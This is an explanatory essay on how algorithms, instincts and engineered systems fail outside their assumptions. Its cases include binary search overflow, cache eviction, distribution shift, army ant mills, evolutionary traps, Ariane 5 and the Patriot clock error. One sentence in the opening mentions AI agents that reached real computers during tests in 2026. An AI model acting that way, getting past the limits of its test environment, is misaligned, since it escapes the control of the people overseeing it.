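# How algorithms and heuristics fail outside their assumptions, and why this matters for large automated systems

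## Procedures, their conditions and the ways they break

A procedure is any fixed way of turning a situation into an answer or an action, such as an animal's instinct, a cook's rule of thumb, a sorting program or a trained neural network. It works because the situations it is used in share some feature. For example, the list is already in order, or the near future resembles the recent past. Most procedures contain no check for that feature. When it is missing, they run exactly as before, and the answer may be worthless even though nothing inside them has broken.

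Failures of this kind have occurred in army ants, a rocket, a missile battery, stock-trading programs, a flu forecast, a hospital alarm, a superhuman Go program, two large internet companies, driverless taxis, language models, and AI agents that reached real computers during tests in 2026.

A *condition* is something that must be true of the situation for a procedure's answer to be reliable. Programmers call it a precondition. A procedure's *range of application* is the set of situations in which all its conditions hold. A *heuristic* is a procedure that takes little time or computation and usually gives a good enough answer, but is not guaranteed to give the right one.

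Binary search, one of the oldest computer programs, is a simple example of a procedure that can fail when its condition is not met. It finds an item in a list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the item, and repeating. A billion entries take about thirty looks. The condition is that the list is sorted. If the program searches the unsorted list 9, 2, 5, 1, 7 for 7, it first looks at 5, which is smaller than 7, so it discards the left half. It then looks at 1, discards that too, and finds 7 in the last place, but only by luck. A search for 9 also discards the left half, which contains the 9, so the program wrongly reports that 9 is absent.

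A procedure used outside its range is unreliable, but it can still give correct answers by luck. This makes the problem harder to notice than if the procedure were always wrong, because a run of lucky answers looks just like evidence that it works.

The false report about the 9 is a *silent failure*, a wrong answer given in the same form and with the same apparent confidence as a right one. A *loud failure* is visible, such as a crash, an error message or a refusal to answer. A *pathological failure* is far worse than an ordinary error, and the procedure's normal operation drives or prolongs the harm. The cause is often *positive feedback*, a loop in which the output changes later input in a way that strengthens the same output. For example, an amplifier howls when someone carries the microphone in front of the loudspeaker. The amplifier is working as it should, and a more powerful one would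 howl louder.

### The midpoint that overflowed

The usual binary search program also requires that the sum of two list positions fit in the integer type that holds it, a condition almost everybody missed for decades. The program finds the middle of a stretch of the list by computing `(low + high) / 2`, where low and high are the positions of the two ends. Many programs store these positions as signed 32-bit integers, whose largest value is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. A larger sum typically wraps round to a negative number.

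Suppose a program searches the part of a very large array between low = 1,200,000,000 and high = 1,600,000,000. To find the midpoint, it adds the two numbers and halves the sum. The midpoint, 1,400,000,000, would fit in a signed 32-bit integer, but the sum, 2,800,000,000, does not. The machine stores the sum minus 2³², which is −1,494,967,296. Half of this is −747,483,648, so the program tries to read the entry at that position.

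*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) made the flaw widely known. Bloch had written the binary search in Java's standard library, and his version was there for about nine years before it broke someone's program. The same line appeared for two decades in *Programming Pearls*, a well-known textbook by Jon Bentley, who had proved the program correct and then tested it. Bentley described the line as taking the average of the two positions, rounded down, which is true of whole numbers in mathematics because they have no upper limit.

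Tests did not expose the gap because the overflow occurs only in arrays of about a billion (2³⁰) elements or more. An array of that many four-byte integers fills four gigabytes, which is all the memory a 32-bit machine can address. Bloch said arrays this large were inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006, and nobody had changed the program in the meantime.

Even on a large enough array, the search fails only for some items. In an array with 1,600,000,001 entries, the first check, at position 800,000,000, works correctly. If the item is in the lower half, the search succeeds because no later sum can exceed 1,600,000,000, but if it is in the upper half, the next sum is 2,400,000,001 and the search fails. A tester who looked up only small values would have found nothing wrong.

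The effect of the overflow depends on the language. Java checks every array position, so the program stops with an error, which is presumably why someone reported the bug. C does not check, and the results are, in Bloch's word, "unpredictable". The program may crash, or it may read whatever is at the wrong address and continue.

A simple repair is `low + (high - low) / 2`, which gives 1,200,000,000 + 200,000,000 in the example, and no step exceeds high. Bloch also offered a version for C, but it had a hidden condition. It added the two signed numbers before converting the sum to an unsigned number, and the C standard leaves the result of a signed overflow undefined, so the conversion could come too late. He corrected it in February 2008, after an engineer at Nokia pointed this out. Within four days of the original post, a reply, *Binary Searches and Mergesorts Still Broken?* (2006), had complained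 that the C fix addressed a symptom rather than the cause and left another problem hidden.

*A survey of binary search* records that programmers went on to argue over whether the bug belongs to the algorithm or to the integer type. The question is less puzzling once the conditions are stated. The algorithm is correct for unlimited integers, and 32-bit addition is correct for sums within its range. The algorithm's sums have to fit that range only when someone combines the two, so inspecting either one alone would not have revealed the bug.

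### Ordinary inputs and worst cases

Many heuristics depend on conditions that are vaguer and harder to test than "the sum must not exceed 2,147,483,647". A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of blocks of data, called pages, from a large, slow one. When the cache is full and the program needs a page that is not there (a miss), a page must be evicted to make room. The standard heuristic is to evict the least recently used page (LRU). It works because real programs tend to request again soon what they requested recently, a property called locality of reference. Roughgarden (2019), in *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis*, describes LRU as using the recent past to predict the near future, and notes that in practice it typically misses less often than rival rules such as first-in, first-out.

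Now suppose the cache holds three pages and a program requests A, B, C, D in an endless loop. When the program requests D, the cache evicts A, the least recently used page. The next request is for A, and to make room the cache evicts B, which the program needs next. Every request misses, whereas a cache with perfect foresight could miss only one request in three on the same loop. This is a pathological failure, since at each step the rule evicts exactly the page that the program is about to need. A program that repeatedly reads a table from top to bottom produces this loop whenever the table is slightly too large for the cache, and a single extra page can raise the miss rate from nearly zero to 100 percent.

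Roughgarden recounts Sleator and Tarjan's observation that every deterministic eviction policy has a request sequence on which it always misses. The sequence uses one more page than the cache can hold, and each request is for the page that is not in the cache. Because the policy is deterministic, anyone who knows it can work out the whole sequence in advance.

A worst-case guarantee covers every possible input of a given size. An average-case guarantee covers inputs drawn from an assumed distribution, so that distribution is one of its conditions. For caches the usual worst-case guarantee is useless, because every deterministic policy does equally badly in the worst case. Albers and colleagues, in a result that Roughgarden presents, proved a better one by assuming locality. They limited the number of different pages that a program may request within any window of consecutive requests. If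 that number grows no faster than the square root of the window's length (at most 1,000 different pages in any million requests, for example), then LRU with a cache of 10,000 pages misses at most 1 percent of the time. No deterministic policy has a better worst case under limits of this kind. The endless loop breaks the limit at once, because four requests in a row touch four different pages and the square root of four is two.

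A heuristic can be worth keeping despite a terrible worst case. The simplex method, which dates from the 1940s, finds the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints and routinely handles problems with millions of variables. In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed problems on which its running time grows exponentially, but those problems are contrived, and people were right to go on using the method. The ellipsoid method, the first alternative with a good worst-case guarantee, cannot compete with it in practice. The decision to keep a heuristic should depend on whether the bad input will ever occur where it is used, which cannot be determined by studying the algorithm alone.

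Average-case success can also depend on a condition that nobody would think to state. Roughgarden gives the example of a group hidden in a random network. A coin toss decides whether each pair of people is linked, and then a large enough group is chosen and all its members are linked to one another. These extra links let a trivial program find the group by listing the people with the most links. But the program fails if enough links between members and outsiders are deleted to bring the members' totals back to the average. The group is, if anything, plainer than before, since its members are still all linked to each other and have fewer links to outsiders. High link counts indicate membership only in the kind of network the program's designer planned for.

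### When the data shift

The conditions under which a trained model works come from its training data, and nobody writes them down. The broadest is that the cases it is used on come from the same distribution as the training examples. A difference between the two is a *distribution shift*, and researchers classify these shifts by what changes and what stays the same. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not, as when a program trained to recognise cats in daylight photographs is used on photographs taken at night. In label shift, some answers become more or less common, but the cases belonging to each answer look the same as before. Hay fever, for example, has the same symptoms in January and May but is far more common in May. In concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes, as when one person welcomes a newsletter that another considers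 spam.

These names are easy to assign but hard to verify. Zhilin Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, says the most common mistake in the field is naming a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable is stable. An engineer who calls the night photographs covariate shift has assumed that the relation between images and labels is unchanged, which unlabelled photographs cannot confirm.

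How much can a shift cost? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit for models that sort inputs into two classes. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the mail of existing users (the source) and then serves a new user (the target). Leaving aside a correction for finite samples, the limit is:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + best joint error

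Source error is the fraction of the source data that the classifier labels wrongly. Two classifiers of the type in use may disagree with each other more often on the source data than on the target data, or the reverse. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two disagreement rates over all such pairs. The best joint error, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target errors that a single classifier of that type can achieve.

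Suppose the filter is wrong on 4 percent of the old users' mail, the divergence is 0.20, and the best joint classifier is wrong on 1 percent of the old users' mail and 2 percent of the new user's, so λ = 0.03. The limit on the filter's error for the new user is then 0.04 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.17. The proof uses the same arithmetic. On the old mail, the filter and the joint classifier disagree on at most 5 percent of messages, because one of them must be wrong wherever they differ. Moving to the new user's mail can raise their disagreement by at most half the divergence, or 10 percentage points, to 15 percent. The joint classifier is wrong on 2 percent of the new mail, so the filter is wrong on at most 17 percent.

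That limit is much higher than 4 percent, but it is still a useful guarantee. With a divergence of 0.90, the limit rises to 0.52, which is worse than the error rate expected from a coin toss. Ben-David and colleagues had this problem when they trained classifiers on Amazon reviews of one type of product and tested them on reviews of clothing. For books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above one half. The formula matched the pattern of the real errors, and they used it for that rather than to predict the size of the errors.

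The limit is therefore reassuring only if divergence and joint error are both known to be small. Divergence is easier to estimate, because it needs no labels. One trains a further classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and if it does badly, the two sets are alike. But Ben-David and colleagues point out that this gives an estimate on the low side, while the guarantee needs one on the high side, which is computationally intractable for the linear classifiers they used. Measuring the joint error, λ, takes labelled examples from the target, and anyone with enough of those could train on them directly. For the reviews, Ben-David and colleagues treated λ as negligible. They had a decent argument, that words of praise are the same whatever the product, but they did not measure it. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that later limits of this type also combine a source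 error, a divergence, and a remaining term that usually cannot be quantified without some target labels.

Ignoring that remaining term can do real damage. A popular family of methods transforms the inputs until source and target look identical, which reduces the divergence to zero. Han Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a case in which this fails completely. The source inputs are numbers between −1 and 0, and the right label is 1 for those above −½. The target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the right label is 1 for those below 1½. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is perfect on both. The transformation adds 1 to every source number and subtracts 1 from every target number. Both sets then fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so no test on the inputs can tell them apart, but the label 1 now belongs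 to the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. Any classifier that is right about a number in one set is wrong about it in the other, so the two error rates always add up to 1, and a model with no errors on the source gets every target case wrong. The formula still holds, because the source error and the divergence are both 0 and the remaining term, which engineers cannot measure, has risen from 0 to 1.

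When a kind of input occurs in use but never in the source data, no training method can guarantee correct answers on it unless something ties the new cases to the old. Zhilin Zhao's argument is to imagine two worlds that agree on everything in the training data but have opposite right answers for the new kind of input. The learner produces the same model in both worlds, so the model is wrong in at least one of them. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, make the general point that success depends on similarities between the source and target distributions, and they study which assumptions about that relationship a learner needs. The model's confidence is a poor guide to these errors, so they can easily go unnoticed. A typical classifier divides 100 percent of its confidence among the classes it has learned, with nothing set aside for "none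 of these", and Zhao notes that networks can be confidently wrong far from their training data.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any gains an algorithm makes on one class of problems equal its losses on the rest. Their earlier *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search* states that all search algorithms perform exactly the same when averaged over all possible cost functions. According to *No Free Lunch Theorems*, a website on the subject, the theorem itself applies to finite spaces and to algorithms that never evaluate the same point twice.

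An example with three boxes shows why this is true. Each box either holds a coin or is empty, which makes eight possible arrangements, and the task is to find a coin in as few looks as possible. A search from the left finds its first coin on the first look in four of the eight arrangements, on the second look in two, and on the third in one. The remaining arrangement has no coins. The counts are the same for a search that starts from the right or in the middle. Choosing the second box based on what was in the first does not help either, because across all eight arrangements the content of one box gives no information about the others.

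Now suppose that whoever hides the coins always fills the boxes from the left. This leaves only four possible arrangements, with zero, one, two or three coins. Searching from the left succeeds at the first look in three of the four, and searching from the right in only one. The algorithms have not changed, but searching from the left now has an advantage because it matches the way the boxes are filled.

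The no-free-lunch theorem concerns performance averaged over all possible problems, not performance on the problems people have. People often misread it as showing that no algorithm is really better than any other, or that general methods of learning are impossible. Nearly all possible functions are patternless tables of values that no formula shorter than the table could describe, so a uniform average mostly reflects performance on problems without regularities. According to Smith, who questions the step in a student thesis, Wolpert and Macready themselves inferred that there are no general-purpose optimization algorithms. Smith's doubt seems well placed, because a method that did well on every problem with some regularity, and worse on noise that nobody wants to search, would satisfy the theorem and still be general-purpose.

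Dismissing the theorem is also a mistake. Cross-validation, the common practice of choosing among models by their results on data held back from training, depends on an assumption about which problems occur, even though it seems to need none. A paper by Wolpert, summarised in Finadium's *“No Free Lunch” algos*, compares it with choosing the model that did worst on the held-back data. Without such an assumption, the two methods do equally well. Cache eviction rules also depend on which requests occur. Evicting the most recently used page misses only one request in three on the loop A, B, C, D, which is as good as a rule that knows every future request, but on ordinary programs it evicts the page most likely to be needed next.

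## Army ants that walk in circles, and animals misled by new surroundings

An animal's instincts, like the rules for a cache, suit the situations that come up most often. Natural selection fitted them to the places where the animal's ancestors lived. When something unusual happens, the animal often has no other procedure, so it keeps doing what used to work.

Army ants hunt in huge raiding parties. The workers are blind or nearly so, and they find their way by following a scent trail and the ants in front of them. Sometimes a group ends up walking in a circle, which biologists call an ant mill, and the ants may keep walking until they die of exhaustion.

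### How a mill forms

Each worker stays where the scent is strongest, keeps close to the ant ahead and lays scent of its own. According to the nature website Discover Wildlife, heavier traffic makes the trail stronger. This works very well on an ordinary raid. Routes that lead to food draw more ants, and the ants form lanes, with those returning in the middle and those heading out on either side. Following the trail works only if the ants that laid it were going somewhere useful, such as to food or back to the bivouac.

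*Army Ants Trapped by Their Evolutionary History* (Delsuc, 2003) describes how a mill begins. A disturbance of the scent trail separates a group of foragers from the main column. The ants at the front of the group have no trail to follow, so they wander. If one of them comes across scent that the group has just laid, it follows that scent and ends up behind the group's last ants. Every ant is then following fresh scent and another ant, just as it would on a good trail, so it cannot detect the loop from what it senses nearby.

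The circle lasts because of positive feedback: the ants strengthen the scent trail they are following. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 ants walk in single file round a circle three metres in circumference at five centimetres a second, so that a lap takes one minute. On an open trail, each ant would pass a given point once, and the 300 small deposits of scent left there would fade. On the circle, each ant passes the same point 60 times an hour, and together they leave 18,000 deposits there. The path soon smells far stronger than anything near it, and an ant that drifts off the edge turns back. A larger group makes the trail stronger still.

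### Mills in the field and in models

In 1921 the naturalist William Beebe described an enormous mill at his research station in the jungle of British Guiana. A colony of *Eciton burchelli* had settled near an outhouse, and Beebe and his companions killed about three quarters of the ants with chemicals. That night the survivors wandered about. At six the next morning Beebe saw a broad column of them crossing the compound. He followed it down to the river and back through the jungle, and found that its two ends met on a fallen log a few feet from the old nest. Most of the ants were carrying eggs or larvae, as they do when a colony moves to a new nest. Beetles and flies that live among army ants were walking with them.

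Beebe measured the circle at 1,200 feet (about 370 metres) and estimated that an ant took two and a half hours per lap. He also timed the ants at 2 to 2¾ inches a second. At that speed a lap would take only one and a half to two hours, so the ants may have stopped on the way.

Heavy rain at noon almost dissolved the column for an hour, but the lines rejoined when the sun came out. The ants were still walking at midnight. By the second morning they had slowed, and many had dropped their loads. The circle broke when an exhausted ant strayed along the beach and several others followed its scent instead of the old path. The rest of the colony followed them into the jungle, and Beebe did not find out whether it survived. The habit of following that had kept the ants in the circle for more than a day also led the last of them out.

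Beebe's colony had just lost most of its members to poison, so his account is better evidence of how long a mill can last than of how often one forms naturally. Schneirla (1944), in *A unique case of circular milling in ants*, analysed a mill of another species, *Eciton praedator*, which formed in the open on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. He compared it with a laboratory mill that the entomologist W. M. Wheeler had seen in a third species, and with the circling of processionary caterpillars and schooling fish. Milling therefore occurs in other colonies and species too, although Schneirla's title suggests that he thought his case was rare.

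Models help show how little an ant mill needs to form. *Exploring the Ant Mill* (Das, 2017) combines two tendencies: ants tend to keep going in the same direction and to take paths that other ants have used. Its equations describe the density of ants at each point rather than tracking individuals. One solution is a ring that doesn't change over time, and Das found in numerical tests that it is stable, meaning that small disturbances die away. Beebe's circle similarly re-formed after the rain, though an hour's downpour is not a small disturbance.

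*A stochastic model of ant trail following with two pheromones* (2015) models individual ants that leave and follow two scents. Ants looking for food follow the scent of ants looking for the nest, and vice versa. In some arrangements the two groups end up following each other in a loop, even though nothing has cut them off. Separation from the column may therefore be only one of several ways a mill can start. The model simplifies ants, however, so the result does not establish that real army ants start mills this way.

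### Why selection keeps a rule that sometimes kills

Evolution has not replaced trail following, even though it can kill thousands of ants. Delsuc argued that the mill is a harmful side effect of an inherited set of behaviours that otherwise serves army ants well. In this set, which biologists call the army ant syndrome, the ants always forage in groups, the colony keeps moving, and the queens are highly specialised for laying eggs. Most other ants send out single scouts, which recruit nestmates after they find food, but army ants send out a leaderless mass. The mass stays together only because its members follow one another, so a colony whose workers stopped following could no longer hunt this way.

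Delsuc built on Brady's *Evolution of the army ant syndrome* (2003), which compared genes and anatomy across army ants. It concluded that they had all inherited the syndrome from one ancestor that lived in the mid-Cretaceous, roughly 100 million years ago. No known army ant species had lost any part of it. On this view, the ants are stuck with the traits they inherited.

Biologists no longer agree that the army ant syndrome evolved in a single ancestor. *Independent evolution of a living bridge* cites work by Borowiec for the view that it evolved separately in the Old World and the New World. If that is right, it weakens Delsuc's argument about history but not his argument about the trade-off. The ants that Beebe, Schneirla and Wheeler watched all belong to the New World group, so they could have inherited their trail following from a common ancestor in either case. If the same set of traits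 evolved twice, its benefits probably outweigh its drawbacks.

A rule that sometimes kills a colony can still leave more descendants than a safer rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colony of strict followers leaves an average of 1.2 successor colonies per generation unless a mill destroys it first, which happens to one colony in 100. The average across all strict colonies is then 1.2 × 0.99 = 1.188. Suppose also that warier ants abandon any trail that has led nowhere for an hour. Their colonies never die in mills, but their raids are more scattered and catch less, so each colony leaves an average of only 1.1 successors. If both kinds start with 100 colonies and have room to grow, after ten generations there are about 560 strict colonies and 259 wary ones. The wary ants would do better only if mills destroyed more than one strict colony in twelve every generation.

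The real loss is probably smaller than in this example, because a mill usually traps a group of workers, and workers hardly ever reproduce. The colony loses their labour, but the queen keeps laying eggs.

The calculation itself assumes that mills strike colonies independently. Suppose instead that a storm comes once in 100 generations on average and drives every strict colony into a fatal mill at the same time. Each colony still has a 1 percent chance of dying in a mill in any generation, and the average number of successors is still 1.188. But the first storm kills all the strict colonies, however many there are by then, and only the wary ants remain. Whether a rule that occasionally kills is worth keeping can therefore depend on whether the deaths are spread out or come all at once, even if the death rate is the same.

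### Cues that stop working

Animals can also get into trouble when their surroundings change. They cannot measure directly whether a beach is safe or a mate is fertile, so they rely on cues that used to go with good results. When people alter an environment suddenly, a cue may stop predicting the result, and an animal that keeps responding to it survives or reproduces less well. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) gave the general description of this failure, called an evolutionary trap, and uses the narrower term "ecological trap" for cases in which the animal chooses a bad place to live.

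In the most severe traps, the cue that once marked the best option now marks the worst, so the animal prefers what harms it most (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019). It would do better with a useless cue, which would leave it choosing at random.

Sea turtle hatchlings usually dig their way out of the sand at night and have to reach the water quickly. They crawl toward the brightest part of the horizon and away from tall, dark shapes. On an unlit beach this takes them to the sea, which reflects the moon and stars, while dunes and trees darken the land behind. Lamps on a road or hotel behind the beach can make the land look brighter than the sea. The hatchlings then crawl inland, where dehydration, predators or cars kill them.

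Biologists can see these mistakes in the tracks left in the sand the next morning. They also test the effect directly by releasing hatchlings in the middle of a circle marked on the beach and recording where each one crosses it. Comparing nights with the lamps on and off lets them separate the effect of the light from other differences between beaches.

The evidence for a stranger trap is less complete. Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle* reports that the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz were in Dongara, Western Australia, in September 1981, where male jewel beetles were flying a metre or two above the ground in search of females, which are large, golden-brown and flightless. Some of the males landed on discarded short brown beer bottles ("stubbies") and tried to mate with them.

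Gwynne and Rentz put four beer bottles side by side on open ground. Within half an hour two of the bottles had attracted beetles, as KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) recounts. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and each stayed until the researchers removed him. One stayed even while ants bit his genitals. Beer did not attract the beetles, because the bottles had been dry for a long time.

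Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggested that the males were responding to the brown colour of the glass and to the way small bumps on it reflected light, much like the pits on a female's wing cases. This is plausible, but four bottles of the same type cannot separate the effects of colour and bumps. That would require bottles that differ in only one of these features. By 2016 rangers in Western Australia were planning to study why males of a related species were attracted to fluorescent safety gear, so brown may not be essential for every jewel beetle.

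A bottle is also much bigger than a female. Before people threw bottles into the bush, a male was unlikely to meet anything so large with the right colour and shine, so he did not need an upper size limit on what he would court.

In an interview for Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Gwynne said that males behave this way because sperm takes few resources to produce. An occasional mistake therefore does a male little harm, whereas a female needs far more resources to reproduce. This is a good reason for males to be hasty, and the argument is of the same kind as the one about the ants. But it holds only if a mistaken male soon gives up and looks for a real female. The males at Dongara did not give up. Rentz recalled in the same interview that ants were dragging them off the bottles and that pieces of many beetles lay on the ground. A mistake that would normally waste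 a few minutes could deprive a male of every later chance to mate.

### Getting out of a mill or a trap

The bottles and lamps were new to the animals that responded to them. A mill can form in a forest that has hardly changed, when rain or some other ordinary disturbance puts the ants into a rare state that their own trail then maintains. Removing the bottle or switching off the lamp takes away the misleading cue, and the same instinct can work again. But a mill can continue long after the rain has stopped, because the ants keep renewing the scent. Something has to break the circle, as the stray ant did on Beebe's beach.

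An ant mill needs a group, because a single ant would lay too little scent to make a trail strong enough to keep it circling. A male beetle can court a bottle on its own, and there is no sign that its visit makes the bottle more attractive to the next male.

Selection has also had much longer to act on the ants' problem than on the beetles'. If the army ant syndrome is tens of millions of years old, selection has had many chances to remove strict trail following, so the behavior's survival is some evidence that its benefits exceed its losses. The same inference cannot be made about male beetles' attraction to brown, shiny objects, because that attraction evolved before bottles existed.

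A species can escape a trap by evolving a different response, but Schlaepfer and colleagues warn that a population can die out if it falls below a critical size before it adapts. *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* presents a model based on the Price equation, which relates the change in a trait's average to how strongly the trait is associated with having more offspring. In the model, damaging habitat that a species already uses is more likely to cause extinction than adding new, misleading habitat. A plausible reason is that some animals can still use the old, good habitat when a trap is added, but may have nowhere good to go when that habitat is damaged. According to the model, rapid evolution may still save many populations. Rapid evolution is harder for sea turtles, because they can take decades to mature, and street lamps and hotels can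 appear along a coast within a single turtle generation.

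## Ariane 5 and the Patriot missile, software used beyond the numbers it was built for

Engineers can calculate beforehand which numbers a program will have to handle, whereas natural selection can fit an instinct only to situations that have already occurred. But in two well-known failures of the 1990s, nobody did this calculation in time. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance program produced a number too large for the space reserved for it, and a Patriot missile battery ran for so long that a tiny error in its clock grew to a third of a second.

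### The loss of Flight 501

Ariane 5, a new European satellite launcher, first flew on 4 June 1996 from Kourou in French Guiana and broke up within 40 seconds. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, put the loss at about 1.9 billion French francs, or 370 million dollars, and a year's delay. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the breakup to the conversion of one number from one format to another.

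Ariane 5 had two inertial reference systems, which used gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out which way the rocket was pointing and how it was moving. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup. The main computer read the active unit's data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct any deviation. The units and their software were practically the same as those on Ariane 4.

Before a launch, each unit runs an alignment routine that finds the vertical and the direction of north. The routine also computes the horizontal bias, which indicates how precise the alignment is and depends on the horizontal velocity the unit senses. The program stored this number in 64-bit floating-point format, then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, whose largest value is 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number could not reach that limit while the routine ran. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity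 five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off.

The times below count from the command to ignite the main engine.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The units enter flight mode, with 50 seconds of alignment still to run |
| 0 | Command to ignite the main engine |
| about 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | The backup unit stops |
| about 36.75 | The active unit stops |
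| 37 to 39 | The nozzles swing to their limits and the rocket veers off course |
| 39 | The rocket breaks up and destroys itself |
| 47 | The alignment routine would have ended |

### Why the number had no guard

The engineers who wrote the alignment software anticipated the danger of overflow, whereas the overflow in binary search went unnoticed for decades. They examined every operation that could cause an error and found seven variables at risk in conversions. They protected only four, because checks take up computing time and the unit's computer had a maximum workload target of 80 percent. They left the other three unprotected because they judged that the values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

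This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, although the Board concluded that nobody had fully understood which values it might take after lift-off. The Board also found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against trajectory data. The project partners had even agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification.

The routine should not have been running, because it assumes that the rocket is standing still at a known position and, once the rocket moves, treats the movement as sensor error. It kept running because of a problem with countdowns on earlier Ariane rockets. The launch team might have to stop the count between nine seconds before ignition, when flight mode began on Ariane 4, and five seconds before, when other equipment started operations that took hours to reset. Continuing alignment for 50 seconds after flight mode began gave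 the ground equipment time to regain control, so the team could restart the count without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989.

Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. The engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The Board presumed that they did not want to change something that worked. On every Ariane 4 flight that used the routine, it had run outside its range of application for about 40 seconds, harmlessly, because the rocket did not need the results. On Flight 501, it caused the crash ten seconds before it would have switched itself off.

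### Two computers with the same fault

The overflow led to the loss of the rocket because of how the units were required to respond to it. The specification required any unit that detected a software exception to report a failure, store the details in memory and shut down its processor. This is sensible for random hardware faults, which the Ariane programme had in mind, because the backup will probably still be healthy. But here the hardware was working, and the backup was running the same program on the same movements, so it got the same excessive number. The backup stopped first, and when the active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later, the main computer had nothing to switch to. The Board described the outcome as the switch-off of "two still healthy critical units of equipment".

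This was a *common-mode failure*, in which several copies or backups fail together because they all rely on the same condition. Suppose each unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a random hardware fault during a flight. If the faults are independent, both units fail on one flight in a million. On a trajectory that overflows the integer, both fail every time, and ten identical units would too. Ant colonies also stop failing independently when one storm drives them all into mills at once.

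Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, argued that engineers should use identical copies only if they have proved the design free of such faults, and should otherwise use units of different designs. Different designs help only if they do not share the mistake. Two teams working separately from a specification that omitted the Ariane 5 trajectory could easily both have chosen to store the value in 16 bits.

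After stopping, the active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern of bits, but the main computer did not recognize it as a sign of failure and read it as flight data. The data indicated a large deviation that had not occurred, so the computer swung the nozzles of the two boosters, and then the main engine's, as far as they would go. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the air tore the boosters loose, and the self-destruct system fired as designed.

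Le Lann thought the main computer should have had a separate task for handling error messages, but he said this would not have saved the flight, because the computer would still have lacked the rocket's orientation. The units could not restart either, because a unit cannot easily recover the orientation in mid-flight. The Board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best estimate. That would have been enough for this fault, because the flight did not depend on the number that overflowed. Shutting down is a poor response to a limit that every copy will reach, as the failure at a Cloudflare size limit showed again in 2025.

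### A tenth of a second at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 other people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The battery of Patriot anti-aircraft missiles protecting the air base there did not fire. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, explained why in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

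When a Patriot radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer uses the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. The system then processes only the echoes from an area around that point, called the range gate. An object inside the gate counts as a confirmed Scud.

The Patriot computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the program multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. In binary, one tenth is 0.000110011001100… and never ends, just as one third never ends in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the program cut the number off after 23 binary places. This made the stored value too small by about 0.000000095, and the clock lost that fraction of a second with every tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error reached 0.34 seconds.

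GAO calculated that the range gate would be off by 55 metres after 8 hours, 137 metres after 20 and 687 metres after 100. These distances assume a missile flying at about 2,000 metres a second. At 3,750 miles per hour, the speed GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the last figure would be about 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because the system lost its target once the gate had shifted by half, after about 20 hours. *Floating-Point Arithmetic & the Patriot Missile Failure* (2023) calculates that rounding the last binary place up instead of truncating the number would have reduced the error to a quarter. The system would then have lost its target after about 80 hours, and the battery had been running for 100.

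To predict where a missile will be, a program needs the time between two detections, so the time since the system was switched on should not matter. If both detection times come from the same faulty conversion, almost all of the error cancels when the program subtracts one from the other. For detections one second apart, about a millionth of a second remains. *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992) explains why the error did not cancel. Programmers had added a more accurate conversion routine, but not in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The old code had relied on both times being wrong in the same way. After the partial repair, the program subtracted an inaccurate time from a more accurate one, and the whole accumulated error stayed in the result.

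The Army had also assumed that no battery would run for long. It had designed the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to Mach 2 in Europe, where batteries would move every few hours to avoid detection. After four hours of running, the shift for a Mach 2 target is about 9 metres. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stayed in permanent positions and faced missiles flying at Mach 5. The target was two and a half times as fast and the battery had been running 25 times as long, so the shift was more than 60 times as large.

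On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after 8 hours. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, it would reach the critical 50 percent after 20 hours. The officials did not calculate this, and they thought the Israelis were unusual in running their systems for so long. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long was too long. Switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

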